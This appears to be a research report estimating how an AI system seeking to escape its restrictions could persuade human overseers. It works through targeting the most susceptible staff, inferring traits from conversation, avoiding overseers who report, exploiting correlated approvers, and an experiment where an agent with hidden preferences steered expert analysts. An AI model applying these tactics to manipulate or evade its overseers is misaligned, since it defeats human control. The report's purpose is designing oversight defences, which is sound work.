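The 43% is a weighted average of the 52% chance when the shortlist includes the highly susceptible person and the 5% chance when it does not.

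Even poor identification of the most susceptible person helps a system persuade someone. A system that could approach only one person, and picked the most susceptible person one time in ten, would succeed about 5.5% of the time, more than five times the rate for a random choice.

Choosing the right person matters most when the system can make only a few requests. It could get a 70% chance of success by asking all 100 people, without knowing anything about them, but any of them could raise the alarm. Asking only the most susceptible person gives it a 50% chance, and only that person could raise the alarm.

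The example of the uneven staff overstates the likely gain. Under the more moderate spread extrapolated from phishing tests, the most susceptible of 100 people would typically have about an 8% chance of complying. A system that could identify that person would be about eight times as likely to succeed as one that picked someone at random, compared with 50 times in the uneven staff. If it could rank the whole staff correctly and approached the ten most susceptible people, at least one would comply a little under 40% of the time. Targeting could therefore matter a good deal even when no one on the staff is extremely susceptible, provided the system can tell who is more susceptible.

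### Herley's model of fraud

Fraudsters also need to find a few compliant people among many who will refuse. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this problem to explain why some fraudulent emails tell an implausible story that most people have already heard, such as the one about a Nigerian prince who needs help moving his fortune.

Herley answers that the fraudster wants sceptical people to ignore the email. Sending it costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes time. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains that some of these people later realise what is happening and drop out without paying. Herley calls them false positives, like healthy patients wrongly flagged by a medical test. An outlandish story puts such people off at the start, so most of those who reply are people who might pay.

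Suppose a fraction d of the people on a fraudster's list would pay if pursued. The fraudster pursues a fraction t of them and a fraction f of everyone else, gains G from each victim and loses C on each false positive. The average profit per person on the list is

d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C

In an invented example, a fraudster gains $1,000 from each victim and spends $20 worth of time on each false positive. A believable email brings 1,000 replies, ten of them from people who will pay. An outlandish one brings 50 replies, five of them from people who will pay. The believable email loses $9,800, because the 990 wasted conversations cost $19,800, while the outlandish email makes $4,100. This illustrates a claim that Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam* quotes from Herley's paper, that a less outlandish message would probably attract more victims and yield less profit.

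The model shows that implausible messages can be profitable, but not that fraudsters write them for this reason. Some may be copying a script that has worked before.

When potential victims become rarer, the number the fraudster finds falls more than proportionally. If d is small, almost everyone on the list is a potential false positive, so the fraudster has to be very strict about whom to pursue and loses many potential victims. In Herley's example, potential victims become ten times rarer and the number found falls by a factor of 1,000, because the share of them that the fraudster finds also falls by a factor of 100.

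### When conversation is cheap

An AI system can hold a conversation for very little money. If each false positive in the example cost 10 cents instead of $20, the believable email would make about $9,900 and the outlandish one about $5,000. The believable email is more profitable if a false positive costs less than about $5.30. With AI, the fraudster therefore no longer has a reason to put off sceptics, and more people are likely to receive messages that are hard to dismiss.

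For a system trying to escape its restrictions, the worst false positive is an overseer who refuses and then reports the request, which could lead the organisation to shut the system down. C, Herley's term for the loss from a false positive, is then very large even if the conversation takes little time. The outlandish message would also be a poor choice, because it works for fraudsters only if the sceptics who delete it do nothing else, and an overseer who receives an absurd request from an AI system has an obvious reason to tell someone.

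How much the system needs to know about its targets therefore depends on what overseers do after refusing a request. If they tend to ignore odd requests, the system can ask everybody and has little need to identify the most susceptible person. If they usually report such requests, the system has to choose whom to ask, and the scarcity of susceptible people makes them harder to pick out.

Herley also describes a circular problem for attackers whose potential victims are rare. They must identify likely victims accurately to find enough of them, but they can learn to do so only by finding many. An AI system inside one organisation would have the same difficulty, because it would have seen few or no overseers comply with a forbidden request. But it might learn from other sources. Language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, and a widely used model talks with millions of people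 who are not overseers.

### Lists of past victims

Fraudsters partly avoid this problem by trading the names of people who have already paid, so a new fraudster can start with a list of them. The seized mail-fraud databases listed fewer than one in 200 Americans, but they included most of the addresses from which postal inspectors later found people sending money to fraudsters.

This comparison is partly circular as evidence of very accurate targeting, because people on the lists receive more letters and so have more chances to pay. A fair test would send the same letters to listed and unlisted households.

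There is no comparable trade in the names of overseers who have lifted restrictions. The closest equivalent is an employer's own records, including the results of its phishing tests. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, a list of everyone who clicked in one test would have contained about an eighth of the recipients and just under a quarter of those who clicked in the next test. Choosing from that list would roughly double a system's chance of picking someone who would click in the next test, which is still far short of the 80% shortlist.

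### How well a questionnaire predicts susceptibility

The main reply to the argument about targeting is that nobody has shown how to predict susceptibility well. In *We will make you like our research*, Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) developed a questionnaire for this purpose, the Susceptibility to Persuasion II scale. Its 54 questions measure ten traits, including self-control and attitude to risk. Modic and his colleagues selected the questions using answers from 779 paid online workers, then tested the scale on 6,609 people who had seen the study advertised on the BBC Future website.

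The participants in the second study resembled a typical technical workforce more than the elderly victims of mail fraud did. About three-quarters had a university degree, and most were between early middle age and retirement. They rated how believable they had found ten common types of fraud. About 42% reported responding to at least one of them in the past three years, and 22% reported losing money or something else of value.

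People with higher scores were more likely to believe a fraud, respond to it and lose something, but the relationships were weak. The overall score accounted for about 2% of the variation in belief, 2% in response and 1% in loss. The ten traits predicted somewhat better when used separately. On a measure where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction, they scored 0.10 for belief and 0.07 for response, the latter even with belief added as a predictor.

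For losses it was 0.31, but only because Modic and colleagues' statistical model also included whether each person had believed and responded to a fraud. Responding multiplied the odds of a loss by almost 12. Knowing who responded is little use for picking targets in advance, since people rarely lose money to a fraudster they never answered.

The 1% figure indicates roughly how well the scale would work as a targeting tool. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who had lost something would outscore a random person who had not about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scale is about as accurate as the model Xu and colleagues built to predict which households would lose money.

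A system with everyone's scores could approach the ten highest scorers in the uneven staff. If the scores ranked 56% of pairs correctly, those ten would include the most susceptible person about 14% of the time, compared with 10% for ten people chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the ten complied would rise from just under 10% to about 12%. For the ten to include the most susceptible person 80% of the time, the scores would have to rank about 93% of pairs correctly.

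This calculation may understate the risk. People with a 50% chance of complying are much rarer than participants who had lost something (22%), and their scores might be more unusual too. If the same weak relationship extended to the most susceptible 1% of people, the shortlist would include such a person about 17% of the time, and the chance of compliance would be about 13%. Reported losses are also a noisy measure of susceptibility, because they depend on which frauds reached each person and what that person remembers. The scale might predict compliance better if everyone received the same request.

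Other features of the study suggest the opposite. Participants described their experiences of fraud before they answered the 54 questions, so remembering a loss may have changed how they described themselves. They also answered willingly, whereas an AI system would usually have to guess an overseer's answers from other information.

### What a system can infer from conversation

Models are already good at inferring some personal facts that people don't state. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of two years of research with more than 80,000 participants, includes work showing that models can do this from conversation. For example, a person may never mention their age or job but reveal both through what they talk about.

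*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation, including demographic, economic and clinical facts. The conversation was an ordinary one, not designed to extract information. But this was the most extreme case in the study, and people discussing their mental health reveal more than engineers discussing a code change.

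A system can also get people to reveal more about themselves. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that chatbots built to collect personal information got users to disclose up to 12.5 times more of it. That figure too is a maximum, but it suggests that a system can learn more about an overseer than they would usually disclose.

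To single out the most susceptible person, an AI system needs both personal facts about people and a way to predict compliance from those facts. Researchers who could ask people about their income, habits and personality still predicted poorly who would fall for fraud. An AI system that inferred all of those facts without error would have no more information than the researchers did.

An AI system that works with the same overseers for months might have better evidence than questionnaires provide, because it would have a record of how they respond to hundreds of real requests. Past behaviour has generally predicted compliance better than traits have. Daily contact could also let the system detect temporary vulnerability, which a single test might miss. No study described here has tested whether a model can use a record of past responses to predict who will grant an improper request, so the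 weakness of questionnaires offers only limited reassurance.

### Tailoring the request

Personal information can also be used to tailor the request to the person. Most research on personalised AI persuasion concerns this tailoring rather than the choice of whom to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring produced a small gain, which was similar whether they put a participant's views into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with personal details, or used a second model to select the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

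Overall, tailoring increased persuasion by only about 5%. If tailoring raised compliance in the same proportion, a 1% chance of compliance would become 1.05%. Choosing the right person could raise the chance to 8% under the extrapolated spread and to 50% in the uneven staff.

The evidence on tailoring is less conclusive for overseers than for voters. The models in these experiments argued about politics and knew a participant's opinions and a few demographic facts. Knowing someone's responsibilities, deadlines and past decisions might help a model more with a request at work. Even so, on present evidence the choice of reader could matter much more than tailoring the message, though fears about AI persuasion often centre on tailored messages.

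### Limiting knowledge and contact

An organisation can make targeting harder by restricting an AI system's access to information about its overseers. The system seldom needs personnel files, phishing-test results or records of who has broken security rules. Those records are worth protecting because they show how people have behaved, and past behaviour is the best predictor of susceptibility.

Such restrictions will always be incomplete. The study of mental health conversations concludes that removing names and other identifiers does not make a conversation private, because a model can infer so much from the rest. An organisation could move overseers between systems more often, so that no system gathers much information about any of them. But overseers would also know each system less well, and might miss a change in its behaviour.

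Restricting whom the system can contact is more dependable, because a system that cannot choose who receives its request cannot target the most susceptible person. If the organisation sends each request to a randomly chosen overseer, a single request in the uneven staff has a 1% chance of success, even if the system has identified the most susceptible person. The organisation still has to limit the number of requests. It also has to choose the overseer only after the system has submitted each request, because otherwise the system could wait until a particular person was on duty.

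Random assignment can be combined with the restricted access described earlier. If an organisation lets only ten randomly chosen overseers approve requests, the average chance per request stays at 1%, although it would be 5.5% if the ten included the highly susceptible person. But some requests need an expert. An overseer who doesn't understand a request may approve it for that reason, so the random choice has to be among people qualified to judge it.

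None of this helps if the system can reach people by another route, as the agent in the AISI incident did over the open internet. AISI had allowed that access for its tests, but a company that uses a model to review code has no such reason to let it write to strangers or contact any overseer outside the approval queue.

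## Whether overseers are harder to persuade than the public

Most participants in the studies described so far were members of the public, or employees with no special responsibility for an AI system. Overseers might be different, because an organisation chooses them, trains them and relies on their expertise. If this removes the most susceptible people, overseers will be less susceptible on average than the public and will differ less from one another, so there will be less reason to worry about one unusually susceptible overseer.

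Selection helps only if the employer can recognise highly susceptible applicants. In the mixed population used earlier, 100 random hires have a 63% chance of including at least one highly susceptible person, who would comply half the time. If a screening test rejected 80% of the highly susceptible applicants and nobody else, that chance would fall to 18%. The chance of a breach after one approach to each overseer would fall from 63% to 45%. But 80% is very optimistic, since the questionnaires and statistical models that researchers have tried on fraud victims do little better than guessing.

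Training does not reliably protect overseers from persuasion, since randomised tests of phishing training found little benefit. Expertise may protect them more, because someone who understands a technical decision should be harder to mislead about it.

### The Anthropic analyst trial

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's post *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), which summarises a randomised trial of this assumption. In the trial, reported in Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, 50 professionals trained in causal inference (the use of statistics to work out what causes what) evaluated an advisory programme for farmers in a fictional cooperative. Each spent about an hour analysing synthetic data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and then recommended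 either extending or ending the programme.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions the analysts had to make before the final recommendation, each with two defensible options. They could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and could choose between two standard methods of comparing farms. They could also assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms, and could count farms equally or weight them by production.

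For each of the five decisions, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's disagreement raised the chance of switching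 by 53 percentage points.

The analysts often had no position to defend. KIberblick reports that the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much smaller. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent preferred it, but this difference was not statistically significant. With only 50 recommendations, the result is consistent with no effect and with an effect of more than 30 points. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and some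 of the accuracy may be luck. Still, the result suggests that an agent can influence a recommendation by influencing the choices that lead to it.

When analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Forgetfulness alone doesn't explain this, because they remembered most of their decisions accurately. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected the agent had been assigned a preference, and that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as the others. An organisation that asks its overseers how much an AI system has influenced them may therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

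### Whether experience protected the analysts

The agent did not reliably have less influence on analysts with more experience, higher self-rated expertise, more education or lower trust in AI, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. The analysts did vary in experience. KIberblick reports that nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from experience. If half of the analysts had been experienced, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would have been about 10 percentage points either way, and larger if each analyst tended to respond similarly to all four decisions. The analysts also knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, whereas an engineer who has worked on one network for years may have firmer views about who should have access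 to it.

A smaller study gives some support to the idea that expertise protects people. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, reports on 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science, who thought aloud while using an AI agent to complete a hiring assessment. People who handed more of the work to the agent completed more of the assessment, but their solutions were more often invalid. Experts were more likely to break the task into parts and check the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less of the assessment. Such checking takes time, which an overseer with a long queue of requests may not have.

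The two studies are compatible. Expertise can help someone spot an invalid solution without helping them resist a one-sided argument for a valid one. In the Anthropic trial, even a careful expert could have checked the agent's arguments, found nothing wrong with them and accepted its preference.

Older research also shows that professionals can be influenced without realising it. The neuroscience publication The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed prices influenced their valuations as much as students' valuations. The agents largely denied this influence, although the students admitted it. In another study, the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers were worse at finding difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. Six people is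 a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that automated help is harmless to the best experts.

Expertise can also decline. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems weakens the critical thinking and skills that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper, not an experiment on overseers, so it does not show how quickly this might happen. If they are right, an organisation that tests its overseers only when it hires them may overestimate their resistance to persuasion a few years later.

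### When the average already shows the problem

The Anthropic trial provides almost no evidence about how experts respond to a flagrant request, and its 86% figure is not an estimate of how many overseers would hand over a password. In every decision, both options were defensible and neither broke a rule, so an analyst without a strong view had little reason to reject the agent's advice. The agent also argued honestly.

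It is more relevant to decisions that look like ordinary technical judgement. Before approving a model for release, a reviewer may have to decide which tests matter most, what to compare the results with and how to treat ambiguous results. An AI system that influenced each choice could make an unsafe release more likely without asking for anything improper. The agent in the trial took sides because its instructions required it to, but ordinary agents have preferences too. KIberblick reports that, without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

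For decisions like these, average susceptibility is a good guide to the danger. A system that tried to influence a randomly chosen analyst would succeed 86% of the time. Picking the most susceptible analyst could raise that to 100% at most, an increase of about a sixth, whereas in the uneven staff it makes success 50 times as likely. Removing the few most susceptible analysts would also do little good, because nearly all of their replacements would go along with the system too.

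The claim that average susceptibility is misleading is therefore strongest for requests so improper that most people refuse them. The trial did not test such requests, and the public and professionals may differ most on them, because professionals know the rules and could lose their jobs.

### Advice that is wrong

Two experiments come somewhat closer to testing harmful requests, because the AI sometimes recommended an option that was worse or false. Neither involved professionals doing their own jobs.

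Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants rated four options for handling a financial or emotional problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, and then discussed the problem with an AI adviser. One option was designed to be the best. Advisers with a hidden objective to promote an inferior option increased participants' preference for inferior options by up to 38 percentage points for financial problems and 20 points for emotional problems.

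Even so, between 76% and 87% of participants called these advisers helpful. Some said, unprompted, that the adviser might have ulterior motives. Such people might alert an organisation to a problem that others miss. However, the choices were hypothetical, and someone who suspects a motive may not report it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn how reliable an adviser is from repeated advice. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, some participants had an AI adviser that always argued for the correct answer, while others had one that always argued for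 the wrong answer or was right half the time. The fifth discussion tested how much they relied on the adviser after the first four.

Participants learned to distinguish good advisers from bad ones only if they saw the correct answer after each discussion. With this feedback, the consistently helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the helpful AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and Jones and colleagues found the two equally persuasive. People generally relied heavily on the AI at first and became more cautious only when they had evidence that it was wrong.

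The second experiment repeated the first without feedback. In the third, conversations with the AI were much more persuasive than a one-line hint giving the AI's answer. In the fourth, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time, and a record of good advice helped AI advisers more than human ones.

These results suggest that overseers need to find out what happened after they approved a request. Programmers often learn quickly whether code runs, but they may not learn for months, if ever, that a change also gave an AI system access it should not have had. Seeing that the code runs could even increase their trust at the wrong moment. In the first experiment, 24 participants had an adviser that had been right four times and then argued for a false answer. Their confidence moved towards that answer by 46 points on average, about the same as the average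 shift for all advisers with that record, whether they argued for a true or a false answer. Participants had been least confident on these questions, so they had little knowledge to help them resist.

The experiments also measured how susceptible each participant was, using the Susceptibility to Persuasion II scale by Modic and colleagues. Each standard deviation on the scale was associated with a 3.9 percentage point increase in persuasion. A person three standard deviations above average, roughly one person in 740, would be about 12 points easier to persuade than the average participant. Feedback made a larger difference, reducing the unhelpful AI's success from 48% to 21%. That drop is equivalent to about seven standard deviations on the scale, although it comes from comparing two separate experiments.

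A difference of 12 points cannot be added directly to a 1% chance of complying with an improper request. If the scale had the same proportional effect on the odds of compliance, someone three standard deviations above average would have about a 1.6% chance, far below the 50% chance of the most susceptible person in the uneven staff. Such a person could still exist without getting an unusual score, because the scale measures how people describe themselves and may not capture what makes them comply.

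Self-rated expertise did not protect people in these experiments. Those who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, were the best at resisting. An employer might therefore learn more from how candidates approach a problem than from how expert they say they are. But the 123 participants in the first experiment were psychology students with an average age of about 22, and believing that one understands physics is not the same as having years of professional experience. The results therefore give more reason to doubt self-assessment than to doubt expertise itself.

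### Financial knowledge and investment fraud

In US surveys, victims of investment fraud have often scored higher on tests of financial literacy than non-victims. In one such survey, published by the NASD Investor Education Foundation in 2006, known victims answered more of the questions correctly than other people did.

This does not mean that financial knowledge makes people more susceptible, because fraudsters may approach knowledgeable people more often. People who know about investing are more likely to have money to invest and to consider offers. Suppose that financially knowledgeable people receive eight fraudulent offers a year and have a 0.5% chance of accepting each one, while other people receive two and have a 1% chance of accepting each. About 3.9% of the knowledgeable group and 2.0% of the others would become victims each year. If the groups were the same size, about two-thirds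 of the victims would be financially knowledgeable, even though a knowledgeable person would be half as likely to accept any given offer.

The surveys have other limits. They tested people after the fraud, and some victims may have learned about finance because of it. Comparisons based on known victims also leave out people who never recognised or reported a fraud, and those people may have known less about finance. Financial literacy questions typically cover topics such as interest and inflation, which are little help in checking whether a salesperson is honest. Awareness of scams is a different kind of knowledge, and Yu and colleagues found that it was lowest among the people who complied.

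The surveys show that many people who know a subject well can still be deceived. Like the knowledgeable investors, overseers receive more requests because of their position. An expert who is half as likely as a junior colleague to approve a bad request, but reviews four times as many, will approve about twice as many.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Fraud victims act on false information and would usually refuse if they knew the truth. An overseer could instead fully understand an AI system's goals and believe that it is right to help. In 2022 a Google engineer came to believe this about one of the company's systems.

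Blake Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation, where his work included testing whether LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, produced discriminatory or hateful language. After months of conversations with LaMDA, he concluded that it was sentient. He presented his case to Google's managers, who rejected it. Lemoine said that LaMDA asked him to find it a lawyer, and that he invited one to his home to talk with it. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. He then published an edited transcript of the conversations, and Google later dismissed him.

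By Lemoine's account, an employee whose job was to test an AI system complied with a request from it, although nothing suggests that LaMDA gained greater access to Google's systems. His experience did not stop him from complying, and he spent so long talking with LaMDA because of his job. LaMDA was also much less capable than current models, and Google had not tried to make it persuade anyone that it was sentient.

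Google said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA, and it knew of nobody else who had made claims like Lemoine's. If that is right, an average across the people who tested LaMDA would have shown almost no effect. But one person in several hundred is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens. People know about the case because it was unusual. There is no count of employees at other companies who reached the same conclusion, or of people at Google who agreed with Lemoine but said nothing.

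The case also does not show that Lemoine would have released LaMDA. Someone can believe that a system has feelings and take its welfare seriously while supporting strict controls, such as denying it internet access. An organisation that treated every such belief as a security risk would misjudge many careful employees and give the others a reason to hide what they think.

### Severe reactions among chatbot users

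AI companies have published figures on rare reactions among the public, though these may not show how many overseers could form an unhealthy belief or attachment. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates implied roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

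The totals are large because there are so many users. The rate for signs of psychosis or mania is 700 per million, or about 0.2 people in a staff of 300. If overseers were like randomly chosen users, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one of the 300 showed these signs in a given week. For heightened attachment, the chance would be about 36%. In most weeks, such a staff would include nobody in either group.

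We can't tell from a weekly rate how many people are affected over a year. The chance that at least one of the 300 shows signs of psychosis or mania during the year would stay at 19% if the same people showed signs every week, but would be close to 100% if they were different people each week. The same uncertainty about whether vulnerability is lasting or temporary arose with fraud victims.

OpenAI counted signs that appeared in conversations and did not show that ChatGPT had caused them. Many people have psychosis or mania for reasons unrelated to AI, and some of them use chatbots. Someone who is ill or attached to a chatbot may also have no interest in helping it escape its restrictions, and Lemoine's case did not depend on any diagnosis. The 0.07% figure is therefore not an estimate of the proportion of overseers who would help a chatbot escape if it asked.

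In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported an Anthropic analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, an overseer who had 20 conversations a day, or about 5,000 in a working year, would have nearly four of this kind. But the rates were higher in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships, and a few users may account for many of the conversations. The figure measures the potential for distortion rather than confirmed harm.

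Overseers spend more time with AI systems than typical users do. OpenAI's weekly figures include people who asked ChatGPT a single question, while an overseer may work with one model all day. Heavy use could increase attachment, as the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests, but it also lets people see the system's mistakes. Published rates for the public cannot show which effect is stronger among overseers, and multiplying those rates by the number of staff gives only a rough idea of how rare these reactions might be.

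### Deceived and convinced overseers

Deception and sincere conviction require different defences. Fraud training teaches people to verify who is asking, look for lies and pause before acting. This may help an overseer who mistakes an AI system's request for a colleague's. It protects much less against an overseer who knows the request came from an AI system, has considered the consequences and believes that granting it is right.

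A deceived overseer will often stop on learning the truth, so a delay or a warning can prevent the breach. A convinced overseer may use a delay to plan, and may look for ways around a safeguard or try to persuade colleagues without any further request from the system. They can also remain highly susceptible for months, so the usual assumption that attempts are independent describes the risk poorly.

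Conviction may be easier to notice, however. Lemoine told his managers what he believed before he went public, and an organisation that gets such a warning can discuss the concern seriously while limiting what the person can do alone. Someone who has decided to act secretly will give less warning, and a test that sends staff deceptive messages would probably miss them. They might recognise every fake message and still open the connection for an AI system they believed they ought to help.

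## How reporting and second approvals change the estimate

The calculations so far leave out two safeguards. An overseer who gets an improper request can report it as well as refuse it, so a larger staff has more people who might report a request, along with more who might comply. Many organisations also require a second person to approve risky acts.

### Compliance before the first report

Suppose an AI system approaches overseers one at a time. Each time, the overseer complies with probability c, reports the approach with probability r, or refuses without telling anyone else. The first overseer to comply causes a breach, and the first report stops the system from approaching anyone else.

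The first approach succeeds with probability c. The chance that the first person refuses silently and the second complies is (1 − c − r) × c, the chance that the third is the first to do either is (1 − c − r)² × c, and so on. If the system never runs out of people to ask, these terms add up to

c/(c + r)

With c at 1% and r at 10%, the chance that someone complies before the first report is about 6% for a staff of 10 and 9% for a staff of 100 or 1,000. Without reporting, it was 10%, 63% and almost 100% for the same three staff sizes. Beyond about 30 people, extra overseers add almost no risk, because somebody has usually complied or reported before the system reaches them.

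Reporting also increases the benefit of lowering average susceptibility. Without reporting, halving average susceptibility from 1% to 0.5% made little difference to the chance of a breach in a staff of 1,000. With a 10% reporting rate, the same reduction cuts that chance from 9% to 5%.

If the system approaches the uneven staff in random order, its chance of success is 9.3%, almost the same as for the even staff. If it knows whom to ask, and every approach goes to a person with a 50% chance of complying and a 10% chance of reporting, it succeeds about 83% of the time. A single approach would succeed half the time, and the remaining successes come from asking again after silent refusals. Someone so susceptible may also be less likely to report. With a 2% chance of reporting, the system would succeed 96% of the time.

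The most important assumption is that one report stops the system. If only one report in four led anyone to act, a 10% reporting rate would have the same effect as a 2.5% rate, and the even staff's chance of a breach would rise from 9% to 29%. Reports can also meet resistance, as in the AISI incident, when accounts run by the agent disputed the student's public warning.

The formula also assumes that each report takes effect before the next approach. If the system wrote to ten people at a time, and reports from each batch came too late to stop anyone in that batch from complying, the chance would be 14%. If it wrote to all 100 at once, the chance would be 63%, as if nobody had reported anything. Limiting how quickly a system can contact people therefore makes reporting more effective.

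### How often and how fast employees report

Reporting rates vary widely between phishing tests. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees reported 5.6% of the test emails and clicked on 12.5%. If a click counts as compliance, the formula gives a 69% chance that someone complies before anyone reports. If only submitting a password counts, which employees did for 3.0% of the test emails, the chance is about 35%. Both figures are rough, because some employees clicked on a message and then reported it.

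Other organisations do better. According to IT Brew's *With phishing Verizon study shows a better self report card* (2024), Verizon found that users reported more than 20% of the phishing tests in its 2023 data. Combined with the 1.4% median click rate for email in Help Net Security's account of Verizon's later report, that would put the chance at only about 7%. The two rates come from different years, so this only illustrates how low the figure could be.

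Training may explain some of the variation. The security company DomainTools quotes Verizon's 2025 finding that users with more recent training reported about 21% of phishing emails, compared with a base rate of 5%. If training caused the whole difference, it would cut the chance of a breach from 17% to 5% for people with 1% susceptibility. But companies that train their staff more frequently may differ in other ways, such as making it easier to report phishing.

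At the company Lain and colleagues studied, employees who used computers for varied work reported 22% of the simulated emails. Those who used computers only for repetitive tasks in specialised software reported 7.6% and were the most likely to fall for the emails. The most susceptible people may therefore be less likely than average to report an attempt to manipulate them.

Reporting is also concentrated in a few people. University employees who had reported one test reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for those who had not. If lasting differences between people explain the whole gap, reporting rates vary much more from person to person than click rates do, with a standard deviation of roughly two and a half times the average. But part of the gap may exist because some people learned how to report.

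How reporting is distributed among overseers matters if an AI system can tell who reports. Suppose 10 of 100 overseers always report improper requests and the other 90 never do, so the average reporting rate is 10%. If each of the 90 has an independent 1% chance of complying, a system that approaches all of them and avoids the other 10 has about a 60% chance of persuading at least one. An organisation should therefore keep reports confidential from the system, and should prefer having many people who report occasionally to having a few who always do.

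Reports may also come too late. Lain and colleagues found that about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report it, one of them within five minutes "with high probability". At the 10% rate, the chance of at least one report that early is about 93% with 25 reports, but only 57% with 8.

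Compliance can be much quicker than reporting. Verizon's latest report gives a median of under 60 seconds from phishing email to entering a password, according to a summary by NINJIO (2026), a security-training company. That time may be measured from when the person opens the email, so it is not fully comparable with the reporting times. Still, a report that arrives after five minutes may mainly help limit the damage from the first person to comply and protect everyone who has not yet answered. A waiting period before an approval takes effect would give reports time to arrive.

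People who have complied seldom report it. Lain and colleagues found that, among employees who fell for a simulated phishing email and saw no training page, 6% reported the email immediately. IT Brew puts the share at just over one in ten among people who clicked in Verizon's data. An overseer who realises they have broken a rule has more to lose by admitting it than someone who clicked a link.

### Requiring two people

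If two people must both approve an act and they decide independently, the chance that both comply is the product of their individual chances. For two members of the even staff, that chance is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. For the two most susceptible members of the uneven staff, it is 50% × 0.505%, or about 0.25%.

The second most susceptible person now matters as much as the first. If that person also had a 50% chance of complying, both would comply 25% of the time. Under the more moderate spread extrapolated from phishing tests, the two most susceptible people in a staff of 100 would typically have about an 8% and a 6% chance of complying. Both would comply about 0.5% of the time, twice as often as the worst pair in the uneven staff, even though neither is extremely susceptible.

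How much protection a second approval gives depends heavily on who chooses the approvers.

| Who has to comply | Even staff | Uneven staff |
|---|---|---|
| Two people chosen at random | 0.01% | 0.0076% |
| The two most susceptible people | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| Any two, after the system asks all 100 people | 26% | 24% |

A random pair from the uneven staff is slightly safer than one from the even staff, because the highly susceptible person can fill only one of the two places. But if the system can ask everyone and needs approval from any two people, requiring the second approval lowers its chance of success in the even staff only from 63% to 26%. An organisation gets the protection suggested by multiplying small probabilities only if it assigns the two approvers itself and prevents the system from trying other pairs after a refusal.

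Reporting makes up for much of this weakness. If the system approaches members of the even staff one at a time, it needs two of them to comply before anyone reports. When each person has a 10% chance of reporting, the chance of that is 9% of 9%, or about 0.8%.

### Shared influence

The calculation for a pair fails if something makes both people likely to comply together. When two people each comply with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their decisions, both comply with probability

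p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

A correlation of zero means that the two people's decisions are unrelated, and a correlation of one means that they always decide alike. With p at 1% and ρ at 0.1, the chance that both comply is 0.109%, about 11 times the 0.01% for independent people. Shared circumstances that made both people comply with about one improper request in 1,000 would be enough to produce this increase.

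Adding more approvers then reduces the risk less than it would if they were independent. Three independent people would all comply once in a million requests. With the same correlation between each pair, a beta-binomial model, used here to represent susceptibility that varies between requests, gives a chance of about 0.02%, or once in 5,000 requests.

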